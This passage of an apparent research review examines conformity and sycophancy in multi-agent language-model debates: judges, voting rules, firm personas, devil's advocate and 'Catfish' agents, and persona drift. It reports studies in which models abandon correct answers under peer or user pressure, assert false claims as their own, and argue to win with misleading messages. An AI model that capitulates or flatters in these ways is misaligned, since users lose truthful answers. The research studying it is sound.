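| Two Llama | 83.70% | 85.25% | 62.00% | 65.60% |
| One Qwen, one Llama | 81.00% | 86.49% | 65.80% | 72.30% |
| Three Qwen | 85.59% | 86.08% | 72.10% | 72.80% |
| Two Qwen, one Llama | 85.91% | 86.65% | 73.00% | 74.20% |

A judge helped pairs far more than trios, probably because two agents that disagree have no majority. For the mixed pair on CommonsenseQA, adding a judge gained 5.5 points, while the best personas gained 1.1. Even with a judge, two Qwen agents that started with one right and one wrong answer on CommonsenseQA ended on a wrong answer 41% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing between the two at random.

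The judge's persona made almost no difference, whether Qwen3-32B or Llama3.3-70B did the judging. Yao and colleagues wrote eight versions of the judge's prompt, ranging from one that told it to insist on correct answers to one that told it to please the debaters. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA stayed around 86% to 87%. One likely reason is that the judge has to pick one debater's answer, and an instruction to please the debaters doesn't help it choose when they disagree. The debaters had no personas in this experiment, so it didn't test whether firm debaters would give a judge better material.

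A check that comes after the debate can also be too late to change the answer. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) found that one round of debate removed nearly all disagreement in panels of models. Replacing each panel member's vote in turn with the result of an execution check then changed the majority in none of 2,037 cases. Firmer agents might have kept enough disagreement for the check to change some majorities.

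A test in the same paper shows how hard it is to act on disagreement. A model that read the whole debate log could overturn the majority, but only 42.7% of its reversals were right. Overall accuracy fell by 1.37 points, which means $j$ was too low to meet the condition above.

If a debate ends only when enough agents agree, a firm agent can delay the decision, and under a unanimity rule it can block it. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker et al., 2025) compared three consensus rules and four voting rules with groups of three Llama 3 agents. Agents delayed the decision in a minority of debates, and rarely for long. With the 8-billion-parameter model on MMLU, 59.5% of debates under the unanimity rule ended after one turn and another 21.7% after two. The agents spoke in order, and later speakers often only polished the first speaker's answer.

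Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that consensus does 2.8% better than voting on knowledge questions, and that voting does 13.2% better on reasoning questions. Much of voting's advantage on reasoning comes from a set of murder mysteries on which the small model failed to follow the instructions under the consensus rules, scoring 28.4%, compared with 54.8% under voting. With the 70-billion-parameter model, consensus was slightly ahead on the same mysteries, at 60.9% against 59.6%. Voting kept a large lead only on a reading-comprehension test.

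Agreeable agents caused the most trouble under approval voting, which lets each agent endorse any number of answers. The small model's agents often endorsed every answer, and 59% of the MMLU debates ended without a decision. Firmness would help under this rule simply because it makes agents choose.

Kaesberg and colleagues also tried a prompt telling agents to assess earlier answers critically and propose new solutions. On StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, the prompt raised accuracy by 1.1 points, which they don't consider a reliable gain. Having each agent write its first answer before seeing the others' raised accuracy by 3.3 points. They warn against prompts that force a particular style of response, because that style doesn't suit every question.

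Telling agents to stand firm can also make them argue to win. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, argue that debates aimed at consensus filter out useful disagreement, while debates between agents with fixed opposing positions encourage misleading messages. They got better results on tasks such as finding errors when they asked the agents to cooperate by giving the judge informative and truthful messages. An agent can do that without giving way, so a firm standard for evidence probably helps more than a firm position.

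### Firm language and firm answers

Newer models may change their language more readily than their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) ran live debates on 50 survey questions about political and social issues. Each debate had two or three agents, drawn from GPT-5.6 models and two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Before each turn, the agent received a friendly instruction to seek common ground, a neutral prompt, or a hostile instruction to test each position and agree only for a substantive reason.

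The instruction strongly affected what the agents wrote. They reported strong agreement with the previous message in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies under the friendly instruction, depending on the group, compared with 9.5% to 19.3% under the hostile one. A separate model that read the replies without seeing the agents' own reports mostly judged them the same way.

At the end of a debate, agents still chose the option they had started with in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. In one debate, two agents both completely disagreed that university matters more for boys than for girls. Under the hostile instruction, one criticized two of the other's reasons, including the claim that university is a fundamental right. The other accepted both criticisms and rewrote its reasons, but kept its answer.

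Survey questions have no correct answer, so Qian couldn't measure accuracy or capitulation. The two agents also began with the same opinion, so they had little reason to switch. The end-of-debate figures combine all three instructions, so they don't show whether hostile debates changed slightly more or fewer answers than friendly ones. But a developer who adds a firm persona and then reads sharper arguments in the log can't conclude that the agents have become more independent without comparing their answers before and after the debate.

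## Does appointing one devil's advocate help the rest of the group?

Appointing a devil's advocate helps a group of language models only a little, and not reliably. In scripted tests, a dissenter helped considerably when it gave the right answer but did almost nothing for the average model when it gave another wrong one. Live groups with an appointed critic have answered some hard questions better, but those experiments don't separate the effect of dissent from that of an extra check.

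A persona prompt changes the instructions of the agent that might give in, whereas a devil's advocate changes the messages that agent receives from its peers. One agent disagrees to make it easier for the others to disagree. The name comes from the Catholic Church, which had an official argue against each candidate for sainthood from 1587 until 1983, according to Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

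### Dissenters among people

Asch found that having one partner who answered truthfully cut subjects' errors to a quarter of the number they made against a unanimous majority. The partner was either a second unsuspecting student or a confederate told to answer correctly. Subjects felt warmly towards the partner but denied that he was the reason for their independence.

The partner could have helped because he broke the unanimity or because he was right. To test this, Asch told a confederate to disagree with both the majority and the subject. Each trial had two wrong lines, one closer to the correct length than the other. When the majority chose the worse line and the dissenter the closer one, the majority's effect fell by about a third, and most of the remaining errors were choices of the closer line. When they swapped choices, errors fell to 9%, about a quarter of the 36.8% in the main experiment,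 so a dissenter who was plainly wrong helped roughly as much as a truthful ally.

The partner had to keep supporting the subject for errors to stay low. In another version of the experiment, the partner answered correctly for six trials, and 18 of 27 subjects never gave in during those trials. When the partner then joined the majority, errors rose at once to about the level of subjects who had faced the majority alone throughout. Errors rose less when the partner left the room for an appointment instead.

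A dissenter who is also wrong doesn't reduce conformity on every kind of question. In 1969 the psychologists Vernon Allen and John Levine tested 103 female students on visual questions and questions of opinion. An ally who gave the subject's own answer lowered conformity on both kinds, while a dissenter more extreme than the majority lowered it only on the visual questions.

The psychologist Irving Janis made appointing a devil's advocate standard management advice. His 1972 book *Victims of Groupthink*, which Zhu and colleagues cite for the recommendation, examined foreign-policy failures by groups whose members had suppressed their doubts. An appointed advocate differs from Asch's dissenter because everyone in the group may know that the advocate is acting.

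Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, tested whether it matters if a dissenter is sincere. In her first study, described in the Spirituality & Health article, four people sat at a table, separated by partitions, and used computers to discuss compensation for an injury. All of them favoured a low sum. The messages each subject saw from the other members were scripted. In the script, one member either agreed with the subject, sincerely argued for a high sum, or argued for it because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical arguments.

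Afterwards the subjects listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts in defence of their original position. Facing a devil's advocate seems to have made them surer of themselves.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared sincere dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group either didn't know the advocate's real opinion, knew that she disagreed with what she argued, or knew that she believed it. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and the dissenter typed the same prepared comments in every condition. Only sincere dissent led people to propose more solutions and more creative ones, and even the advocate known to believe her own arguments had no such effect.

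Nemeth thinks people engage differently with someone who is playing a part because they can't hope to change that person's mind. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview in Behavioral Scientist, she says that even a wrong challenge to a majority "liberates people".

Other research is more favorable to the appointed role, though it compares the role with a different alternative. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Some used a devil's advocate and others used dialectical inquiry, in which the critic must also offer a counterproposal. The groups with a devil's advocate worked from better assumptions but took longer to produce a plan.

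None of these later studies measured how often people kept a correct answer. Nemeth counted thoughts and solutions, and Stone and colleagues judged plans. Their studies address whether dissent makes a group think harder, not whether it stops people from giving in, which is the question Asch's experiments address.

It's also unclear whether Nemeth's finding carries over to models. Her subjects knew that the experimenter had assigned the advocate's role. In a group of models, the developer decides whether the other agents' prompts mention the role. If they don't, an appointed dissenter's message can look the same as a sincere one.

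### A second wrong answer

Zhu and colleagues tested the idea on four small open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their Devil's Advocate is one extra scripted participant that gives a wrong answer different from the majority's. It doesn't argue, and the prompt doesn't call it a devil's advocate. This makes it closer to Asch's wrong dissenter than to the devil's advocate Janis recommended.

On MMLU, the extra participant clearly helped Gemma2 and Llama3, the two models that had conformed most, but made less difference for Mistral and Qwen2, which had conformed less. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it worked about as well on opinion questions as on factual ones, unlike the extreme dissenter in Allen and Levine's experiment. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model may learn opinions in training in much the same way as facts, which would make the distinction less important for a model than for a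 person.

They also tried the method on sycophancy, using trivia questions where the user states a wrong belief. Adding a second wrong answer to the user's message had a large effect on both versions of Llama-3-8B:

| Model | Repeats the user's error | With a wrong dissenter | Answers correctly | With a wrong dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base version | 63.2% | 41.4% | 36.8% | 57.8% |
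| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 25.2% | 12.4% | 74.8% | 87.6% |

Repeated errors and correct answers add up to at least 99% in every case, so the models almost never adopted the dissenter's answer. Like Asch's extreme dissenter, the extra wrong answer seems to have weakened the influence of the first wrong answer without drawing the models to the second. But this test used a single user rather than a majority, and it covered only one small model in two versions.

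Hussain and Nielbo repeated the group test with their 23 larger models and found almost no average effect. The largest change in resistance was a 1.5-point gain on MMLU (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +5.4). The intervals for GPQA and SimpleQA also include zero.

The averages also hide a split between models. The dissenter lowered resistance in 14 of the 23 models on MMLU and in 12 on GPQA. The MMLU average rose anyway because the gains in a minority of models outweighed the losses. This would fit the pattern in Zhu and colleagues' results if the models that gained were the most easily swayed, but the averages don't show whether they were.

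The two experiments differ in other ways that may matter. Zhu and colleagues added a participant and kept the whole majority, while Hussain and Nielbo kept the group at four and made the majority smaller. The smaller majority should have favoured Hussain and Nielbo's version, which makes its weak result more informative. The prompts also describe the peers as participants in an experiment in one case and as AI assistants in the other.

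A dissenter can also do harm when the majority is right. When three peers gave the right answer and one gave a wrong one, receptivity fell on all three question sets, by up to 3.7 points. The confidence intervals touch or just cross zero, so this drop is also uncertain, but the evidence for it is at least as strong as the evidence for the benefit.

### A dissenter with the right answer

A dissenter who gave the right answer helped much more. Hussain and Nielbo found that conformity with three wrong peers and one correct one was lower than with four wrong peers, by 7.5 points on MMLU, 8.8 on GPQA and 16.0 on SimpleQA. Every model in this test had answered correctly when alone, so the dissenter supported the model's original answer, as the ally did in Asch's experiments.

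Hussain and Nielbo conclude that disagreement alone doesn't steady a model, and that the effect depends on what the dissenter says. They note that Allen and Levine also found an ally more helpful than an extreme dissenter. The parallel is only partial, because Allen and Levine's extreme dissenter did help on visual questions, as did both of Asch's wrong dissenters.

Some of the ally's advantage is simple arithmetic. Suppose that peers answer independently, that each picks the right one of $m$ options with probability $r$, and that mistaken peers spread evenly over the wrong options. Each peer who names an answer then multiplies its odds, relative to an answer that the peer didn't name, by

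$$\lambda = \frac{r(m-1)}{1-r}$$

If $n_X$ peers give the majority's answer and $n_Y$ give the model's own, the peers multiply the odds of the majority's answer over the model's by $\lambda^{\,n_X-n_Y}$. When four wrong peers agree, the margin $n_X - n_Y$ is 4. It falls to 3 if one of them switches to a third answer, and to 2 if one switches to the model's answer. An ally therefore lowers the margin twice as much as a peer who gives a third answer, because it takes a vote from the majority and adds one for the model.

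With four options and peers who are right 60% of the time, $\lambda$ is 4.5. Four unanimous peers favour their answer by about 410 to 1. This falls to 91 to 1 if one of them dissents with a wrong answer, and to 20 to 1 if one sides with the model. A model that treats its peers as independent witnesses should usually switch in all three cases, unless it is very sure of its own answer.

Conformity in Hussain and Nielbo's experiment did rise steadily with the margin:

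| Scripted peers | Margin | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong | 1 | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Three wrong, one right | 2 | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong | 4 | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |

A wrong dissenter leaves a margin of 3. If models only counted votes, and conformity rose evenly between margins of 2 and 4, a wrong dissenter would reduce conformity by half as much as an ally does, or about 4 points on MMLU, 4 on GPQA and 8 on SimpleQA. The MMLU result of +1.5 points is compatible with this, since its interval extends to +5.4. The GPQA and SimpleQA results are too low, since their intervals end at +2.8 and +3.9.

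A wrong dissenter may appear to help less than an ally partly because the figures for the dissenter measure resistance and those for the ally measure conformity. A model that leaves the majority for the dissenter's wrong answer lowers its conformity without raising its resistance. However, this can't explain the whole gap on SimpleQA, because answers that were neither correct nor the majority's never made up more than about 9% of the total.

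Another explanation is that an ally helps by putting the right answer into the prompt. In Hu and Qu's experiment, a repeated wrong answer swayed small models even without a speaker, which suggests that the words themselves have an effect. This effect should be easiest to see on SimpleQA, which offers no list of options, so only the ally's line mentions the right answer. The ally lowered conformity by the most points on SimpleQA, but this was less than a quarter of the starting rate, compared with a third on MMLU. An experiment that added the right answer to the prompt without attributing it to a peer could separate the two explanations.

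A dissenter who gives a wrong answer may help people more than models. Zhu and colleagues describe the usual distinction between normative conformity, which aims at approval, and informational conformity, which comes from believing that the group knows better. A wrong dissenter relieves normative pressure by showing a nervous person that the group tolerates disagreement, but adds little information about the answer. If models conform mainly because they treat peers' answers as information, a wrong dissenter would help them much less.

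### Can a developer appoint an ally?

A developer who appoints a dissenter as a remedy can't ensure that it will be correct. A strict devil's advocate opposes whatever the group believes, so it is wrong whenever the group is right. When the group is wrong, the advocate still has to pick the right answer from the remaining options, and on a four-option question a random pick is right a third of the time.

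Hussain and Nielbo's MMLU figures allow a rough estimate of whether the advocate helps. As before, $a$ is how often an agent is right against unanimously wrong peers, and $b$ is how often it is wrong against unanimously right peers. If a drop in conformity counts as an equal gain in resistance, an advocate that guesses raises the agent's resistance by about $\tfrac{1}{3}\times 7.5 + \tfrac{2}{3}\times 1.5 = 3.5$ points in the first case and lowers its receptivity by 3.7 points in the second. The advocate therefore helps only if $a$ is at least slightly larger than $b$.

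This condition is easier to meet than the persona's, which required $a$ to be about 2.1 times $b$. But in the earlier example of five independent agents, each right 75% of the time, $b$ was 27 times $a$. Even an advocate that always found the right answer when the group was wrong would need $a$ to be about half of $b$. The calculation is crude, and it leaves out questions on which everyone starts right and the advocate can only mislead. It suggests that appointing a dissenter makes sense where the group's first answer is often wrong, but is a poor default elsewhere.

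### When a dissenter made things worse

In one BenchForm case, a single dissenter seems to have increased conformity, although smaller majorities usually had less influence. Weng and colleagues varied how many of the six scripted peers belonged to the majority. For Llama3-70B under the Doubt protocol, the share of correct answers lost fell from 69.9% with a majority of six to 32.6% with a majority of three, a much bigger change than shortening the peers' history produced. The step from five to six mattered most, which Weng and colleagues compare to the power of unanimity over people.

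Dissent had the opposite effect on Qwen2-72B under the Trust protocol. When one of the six peers dissented, the share of correct answers that the model lost rose from 30.0% to 39.9%. Weng and colleagues say only that a single dissenting opinion may have made conformity worse.

The script may explain the reversal. Weng and colleagues had five peers answer several questions correctly in the earlier rounds while the sixth, the dissenter, answered them wrongly. In the last round, the five answered wrongly and the dissenter answered correctly. A model that judged its peers by their record therefore had grounds to avoid the right answer, because the dissenter had given it. This explanation is untested, and Llama3-70B did not show the same reversal.

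BenchForm's majority-size results don't isolate the effect of breaking unanimity because, given the dissenters' history, changing the size of the majority also changes how reliable the group appears. The results do suggest that a standing devil's advocate risks being ignored. An agent that objects to every answer will soon have a poor record in any group that is usually right, and its peers may discount it when it is correct.

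### An opponent and a judge

The best-known live version, from *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023), predates all these experiments. It has two debaters and a judge. The first debater answers the question. The second is told that it disagrees with the first and must give its own answer and reasons. After each round, the judge either declares a solution or lets the debate continue, for at most three rounds.

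"Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate" tries to fix a problem with asking a model to review its own work, which is that it tends to repeat its first answer. In the paper's method, one model argues against another's answer and a third judges the debate. One of the test sets has 200 arithmetic questions with tempting wrong answers. For example, one question asks how many times a circle turns when it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. The tempting answer is 3, but the opponent pointed out that the trip around the larger circle adds another turn, and the judge accepted the correct answer, 4.

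GPT-3.5 solved 26.0% of these questions alone, 27.5% when it reviewed its own answer, 29.5% when it took a majority vote over several attempts, and 37.0% with the debate. The newer GPT-4 solved 51.0% alone. The appointed opponent made the group more accurate, but these were questions that GPT-3.5 alone got wrong about three times in four. This fits Smit and colleagues' finding that the same kind of opponent hurt accuracy on medical questions and helped on trick arithmetic questions.

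Liang and colleagues varied the wording of the instruction to disagree and found that moderate disagreement produced the best translations. Debaters told to disagree on every point disagreed 98.8% of the time, and the translations were worse. The researchers suspect that the debaters began arguing to win.

The judge also favored the opponent. In 200 debates about translations with GPT-3.5 in every role, the judge chose the opponent 104 times and the first debater 87 times. With GPT-4 in every role, the counts were 124 and 67. Liang and colleagues think this is part of why the method works, because the first debater is often wrong on difficult tasks. The tendency would be a problem on easy questions, although they didn't test that.

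When the two debaters were different models, a GPT-4 judge mostly chose the side GPT-4 had argued. Liang and colleagues interpret this as favouritism, but GPT-4 was also the stronger model, so it probably deserved some of those wins.

This kind of debate differs from Asch's ally experiments because it has no bystanders whom the dissenter could free from pressure to conform. The benefit depends on whether the judge can recognise the better answer. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) still uses this design in one debate, telling one agent to defend an answer it receives and the other that it disagrees. Neither debater is free to weigh the question, so the judge has to do all the weighing.

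Other systems appoint a critic without requiring it to disagree. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses a skeptic that challenges weak reasoning and looks for inconsistencies, alongside agents that read the evidence, verify answers and combine them. In later rounds, every agent has to say whether its peers have stronger evidence and whether it will change its answer. Unlike a strict devil's advocate, which is wrong whenever the group is right, this kind of skeptic can accept the group's answer if it finds no fault.

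### A catfish among the doctors

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Silence is Not Consensus*, built the most elaborate live dissenter, for medical questions. They call it the Catfish Agent, after the story that a catfish in a tank of sardines keeps them moving and alive. It is meant to counter what they call silent agreement, in which a team of models settles on a diagnosis without real discussion.

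A moderator model first rates each case as basic, intermediate or advanced, and the dissenter's freedom grows with the difficulty:

- **Basic:** the moderator makes a diagnosis alone. The Catfish Agent reviews it and comments if it finds a significant problem.
- **Intermediate:** several specialist agents give their own diagnoses and then discuss them. The Catfish Agent has a specialty too, and it watches for weak arguments, missed diagnoses and premature agreement.
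- **Advanced:** several teams work on the case in turn. The Catfish Agent moves between them and chooses its own medical role.

The Catfish Agent also adjusts its tone, asking gentle questions when the group has started to agree on thin evidence and challenging it bluntly when everyone has agreed quickly and uncritically. It can also decide not to intervene. In one case, a team was choosing between two similar drugs for a patient with kidney disease and high blood pressure. The agent took the role of a kidney specialist, objected that neither drug would deal with the blood pressure, and proposed a different one, which the team adopted.

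The evidence that silent agreement causes errors is weaker than Wang and colleagues suggest. They report that, on hard questions from the MedQA set, silent agreement preceded 61.9% of the errors made by an earlier medical system, MedAgents, and 68.1% of those made by a second system, MDAgents. But 64.0% of all the questions ended in silent agreement in MedAgents, and 61.0% did in MDAgents. Errors were therefore no more likely than correct answers to follow silent agreement in MedAgents, and only somewhat more likely in MDAgents.

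In their most informative experiment, they added the Catfish Agent step by step, with GPT-4o in every role. The last two columns cover only intermediate cases, where silent agreement is most likely.

| Version | Accuracy, all cases | Cases that ended in silence | Correct when agents did discuss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Catfish Agent | 36% | 21 of 34 | 5 of 13 |
| Advises the moderator only | 39% | 17 of 33 | 6 of 16 |
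| Joins the team only | 44% | 10 of 30 | 10 of 20 |
| Both, neutral tone | 45% | 10 of 43 | 15 of 33 |
| Both, adjusted tone | 50% | 6 of 35 | 16 of 29 |

The groups became more accurate as well as more talkative. Measuring the group's final answer was right, because Hao and colleagues showed that discussion can improve individual answers without improving the group's. But if the set has 100 questions, as the whole-number percentages suggest, the 14-point gain has a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 28 points. The 5-point gain for the adjusted tone could easily be due to chance.

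The experiment also can't show that dissent caused the gain, because the Catfish Agent adds a reviewer and more discussion. Wang and colleagues didn't test an extra reviewer that wasn't told to challenge the work. The accuracy of cases with discussion is hard to interpret because each version discussed a different set of questions.

The team without the Catfish Agent scored 36%, below the 39% that a single GPT-4o scored when it reasoned step by step. Adding the dissenter took the team well past the single model. It also put the team 2 points ahead of the best competitor, AFlow, which searches automatically for a good sequence of model calls and scored 48%.

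Across nine sets of hard medical questions and two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the full Catfish Agent system had the best score in 12 of 18 comparisons. It did poorly on medical questions from MMLU, where GPT-4o scored 28.8% with the Catfish Agent and 38.4% with AFlow. Wang and colleagues say this is because those questions need little reasoning, which leaves a team less to discuss.

### The dissenter's vote

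An appointed dissenter also takes the place of an ordinary member. Suppose five agents are each right 75% of the time on a question with two options, and their errors are independent. Their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If one of them becomes a devil's advocate and its vote no longer counts, the other four reach 84.4%, with ties broken at random. The advocate would have to improve the others' answers enough to raise the group's accuracy by about 5 points just to make up for the lost vote.

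The loss is smaller for copies of one model, because they tend to make the same mistakes and the fifth vote adds little. A developer can also avoid the loss by adding the dissenter as an extra agent that argues but doesn't vote, though the additional text costs money. In Wang and colleagues' system, the moderator makes the final decision, so the Catfish Agent can influence the answer only by persuading someone.

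## How long does the effect last?

The effect of an independence or skeptic persona probably weakens as a discussion gets longer, but this is mostly an inference. In the main persona studies, BenchForm and the tests by Hussain and Nielbo, each model answered a question only once after reading its peers' answers. Most evidence on durability comes from experiments on longer pressure without a persona, and on other kinds of persona in long conversations.

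### Longer pressure without a persona

In BenchForm, Weng and colleagues found that a longer history of the peers' earlier answers made models conform more and act less independently. When the history grew from one question to five, the independence rate fell from 35.1% to 28.6% for Llama3-70B and from 61.1% to 57.6% for Qwen2-72B.

With all five earlier questions in the prompt, the persona raised the independence rate by 11.4 points for Llama3-70B and 11.0 for Qwen2-72B. The four extra questions had lowered the rate by less, 6.5 and 3.5 points. So a persona at the top of the prompt can still work when a few hundred words of misleading history follow it. But the persona wasn't tested with a shorter history, so we don't know whether its effect had already weakened.

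In live debates the pressure also seems to grow. Yao and colleagues found that agents flattered each other least in the first round and became less willing to defend correct answers in later rounds. They recommend stopping after two or three rounds. Their flattery score covers only cases where the agents still disagree, and the disagreements left in round four probably aren't typical of those in round one, so part of the trend may come from which questions remain.

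The longest test uses a simulated user instead of peers. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), one model plays a user who is mistaken, polite and impossible to convince. For up to 25 turns, this user reads the target model's last reply and writes a new one-sentence challenge, choosing from 24 tactics such as emotional appeals. A conversation ends when the target asserts the false claim as its own view. The table shows how many of 100 conversations about false factual beliefs had ended that way.

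| Model | By turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 15 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 53% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 70% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 85% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 96% | 97% |

Rates were lower when the user took a stereotype for granted, at 20% to 62% after 25 turns. Both sets of figures come from tests with a minimal system prompt and no persona. The factual figures include the 2% to 8% of questions that the model never answered correctly.

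A test that stops after one answer would miss most of these failures. A cumulative rate can only rise, so the increase doesn't show that each model's resistance wears down. GPT-5.6 Terra gave in on 45 of 100 questions in the first ten turns and on 20 of the remaining 55 in the next fifteen, so its risk per turn fell. The remaining questions were presumably the ones it answered most confidently. An agent with a small, constant chance of giving in each round would also fail more often in longer debates. A persona that halved this chance would delay many failures without preventing them.

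Tang and colleagues also found that challenges written in response to the target's replies caused many more failures than challenges written in advance. Scripted peers can't respond to a dissenter, so tests that use them may understate how hard live peers are to resist over several rounds. But a live peer may concede, which the simulated user never does.

### Debaters told to defend their views

Two earlier results give a rough idea of how a firm prompt's effect changes over several rounds of debate. The gain from Cui and colleagues' anti-conformity prompt shrank between the first revision and the second, though noise could explain the drop. Yao and colleagues gave their debaters personas for all five rounds and found almost no gain at the end. They didn't publish round-by-round results for each persona, so the benefit may have faded or never existed.

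Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, ran a more direct test of whether agents hold their views when told to defend them. They gave groups of five GPT-3.5 agents different nationalities and had them discuss questions from international opinion surveys, such as whether to admit Ukraine to the European Union within ten years. The experiment had three stages:

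1. Each agent answered the question privately. The researchers dropped agents whose answers didn't fit survey data from their assigned country.
2. The group discussed the question, with a manager program choosing who spoke next. In the debate version, the prompt told agents to take a stance, defend it and counter the others' arguments. In the collaboration version, it told them to work together.
3. Each agent answered the question privately again.

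Agents told to defend their views were less likely to still hold them at the end:

| Agent's position before the discussion | Kept opinion after debate | Kept opinion after collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with all four others | 71.0% | 84.5% |
| In a majority of four against one | 53.7% | 70.6% |
| Alone against four | 46.5% | 56.5% |
| In a minority of two against three | 41.1% | 60.3% |
| Alone, with another lone dissenter, against three | 24.2% | 48.4% |
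| All five agents disagreed | 18.8% | 32.6% |

In the full results, agents kept their opinion less often after debate for eleven of the twelve positions. Agents also claimed a nationality other than their own in 3.1% of debate messages, compared with 0.3% of collaboration messages. In the debate about Ukraine, for example, the Spanish agent began a message with "As the French agent". After debate, 15.6% of final opinions matched neither the agent's first answer nor anything said in the discussion, compared with 8.9% after collaboration.

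The instruction to defend one's views did seem to work at the beginning. The agent that spoke first often abandoned its private opinion in its opening message, apparently because it knew which nationalities were in the group, but it did this less often in debates than in collaborations. By the end, however, the instruction was associated with less stable opinions.

Baltaji and colleagues attribute the slippage to the fact that a model receives its role and the conversation as one text. Unlike a person, whose identity exists apart from the conversation, a model has only a few words in its prompt that define its role, and a long chat can outweigh them. This explains why personas slip, but not why they slip more in a debate. Agents told to argue may write longer and more forceful messages, which would put more opposing text in every agent's prompt, but the researchers didn't test this.

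The experiment is weak evidence about independence personas. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and survey questions have no correct answers, so changing one's mind after hearing good arguments isn't a failure. When all five agents in a debate started out agreeing, 29% of agents still changed their opinion afterward. Pressure from a majority can't explain this, but the wording of the final question might, since it included an instruction to think step by step and the first question did not. That wording was the same after debates and collaborations, so it can't explain the difference between them.

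### Personas fade in long conversations

Persona drift is a model's gradual departure from an assigned character. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, measured it in 1,200 conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. The persona was a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them from the student. After every four turns, four models rated the latest exchange for ADHD symptoms on an 18-item scale from 0 to 54.

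Without any reminder, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so most of the persona had disappeared after 14 replies. The researchers tried three kinds of reminder:

- **A short reminder:** two sentences telling the model to remember the persona in its system prompt. This slowed the decline by 22% to 27%.
- **The whole persona again:** this slowed the decline by 35% to 38%.
- **A tailored instruction:** another model compared the student's recent behavior with its behavior at the start and wrote a few sentences on what to correct. This slowed the decline by 87%, and the score ended at 18.9.

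None of the reminders stopped the drift completely. Each one appeared in the prompt only for the student's next reply, and its benefit lasted about as long. When the whole persona was repeated on a fixed schedule, the score rose by 0.8 points on average between ratings if a reminder was given in that interval, and fell by 5.2 points if not. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit, because the intervals without a reminder include the steep decline at the start of each conversation.

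An independence persona could last longer than this student persona, or fade sooner. The student has to show symptoms in every reply and may run out of school incidents that bring them out. An independence persona has to affect only one decision per round, whether to change the answer, and the peers' messages bring up that decision each time. But the short reminder worked only for the student with severe symptoms and had no significant effect for the one with moderate symptoms. Leins and colleagues suggest that a general reminder may be too vague to bring back a subtle persona, and a mild independence prompt is also subtle.

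Li and colleagues (2024) found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation and suggested that one cause is the system prompt's shrinking share of the text the model reads. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) notes that these were conversations of LLaMA-2-70B with itself, a setup close to a group of identical agents.

The persona in Hussain and Nielbo's test was 26 words long and competed with only about 15 words from the four peers combined. In Yao and colleagues' debates, agents could write 100 words per round, so a pair could produce about a thousand words in five rounds. A text's length doesn't determine its influence, but the scripted test was clearly a favourable setting for the persona.

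Drift also depends on the model and the conversation, according to studies of the default assistant character that developers train into a model. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that models' internal states drifted only slightly in conversations of up to 15 turns about coding or writing, and most in conversations about therapy or philosophy. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports substantial drift for some models in coding sessions that ran to thousands of steps. In its test of 23 models from 10 organisations, some drifted strongly and others weakly. In a separate test of when drift begins, some models drifted almost at once, others after dozens of steps, and one hardly at all. Groups that answer exam questions for two or three rounds are closer to the short coding conversations, so drift may matter little for them. It matters more for agents that work together for hours.

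### Other wordings and other models

A persona that helps one model can hurt another. For example, the independence persona made 8 of 23 models less resistant on MMLU. Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, give evidence that a persona's effect still varies in this way over several turns, and that the best wording depends on the task.

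The researchers tested models in five-turn conversations with a user who kept disagreeing, and counted how many turns each model held its position. In the debate task, they assigned the model a side on a controversial question, and the user repeated the same sentence of disagreement four times without giving any argument. In the false-belief task, the user asked a question that assumed something false, then defended the assumption with growing confidence.

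One of their prompts, "You", encourages the model to think independently, much like an independence persona. Another, "Andrew", describes an independent thinker in the third person and has the model reason as that person. The idea comes from research on people who talk to themselves by name to gain distance from a situation. The table compares both with a plain "helpful assistant" prompt for five of the eleven models.

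| Model | Debate, plain | Debate, "You" | Debate, "Andrew" | False belief, plain | False belief, "You" | False belief, "Andrew" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 4.90 | 4.83 | 2.92 | 3.25 | 3.04 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.47 | 4.59 | 4.74 | 2.92 | 3.08 | 3.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.16 | 3.27 | 4.40 | 2.88 | 3.28 | 2.87 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.25 | 2.36 | 3.87 | 1.86 | 2.00 | 1.74 |
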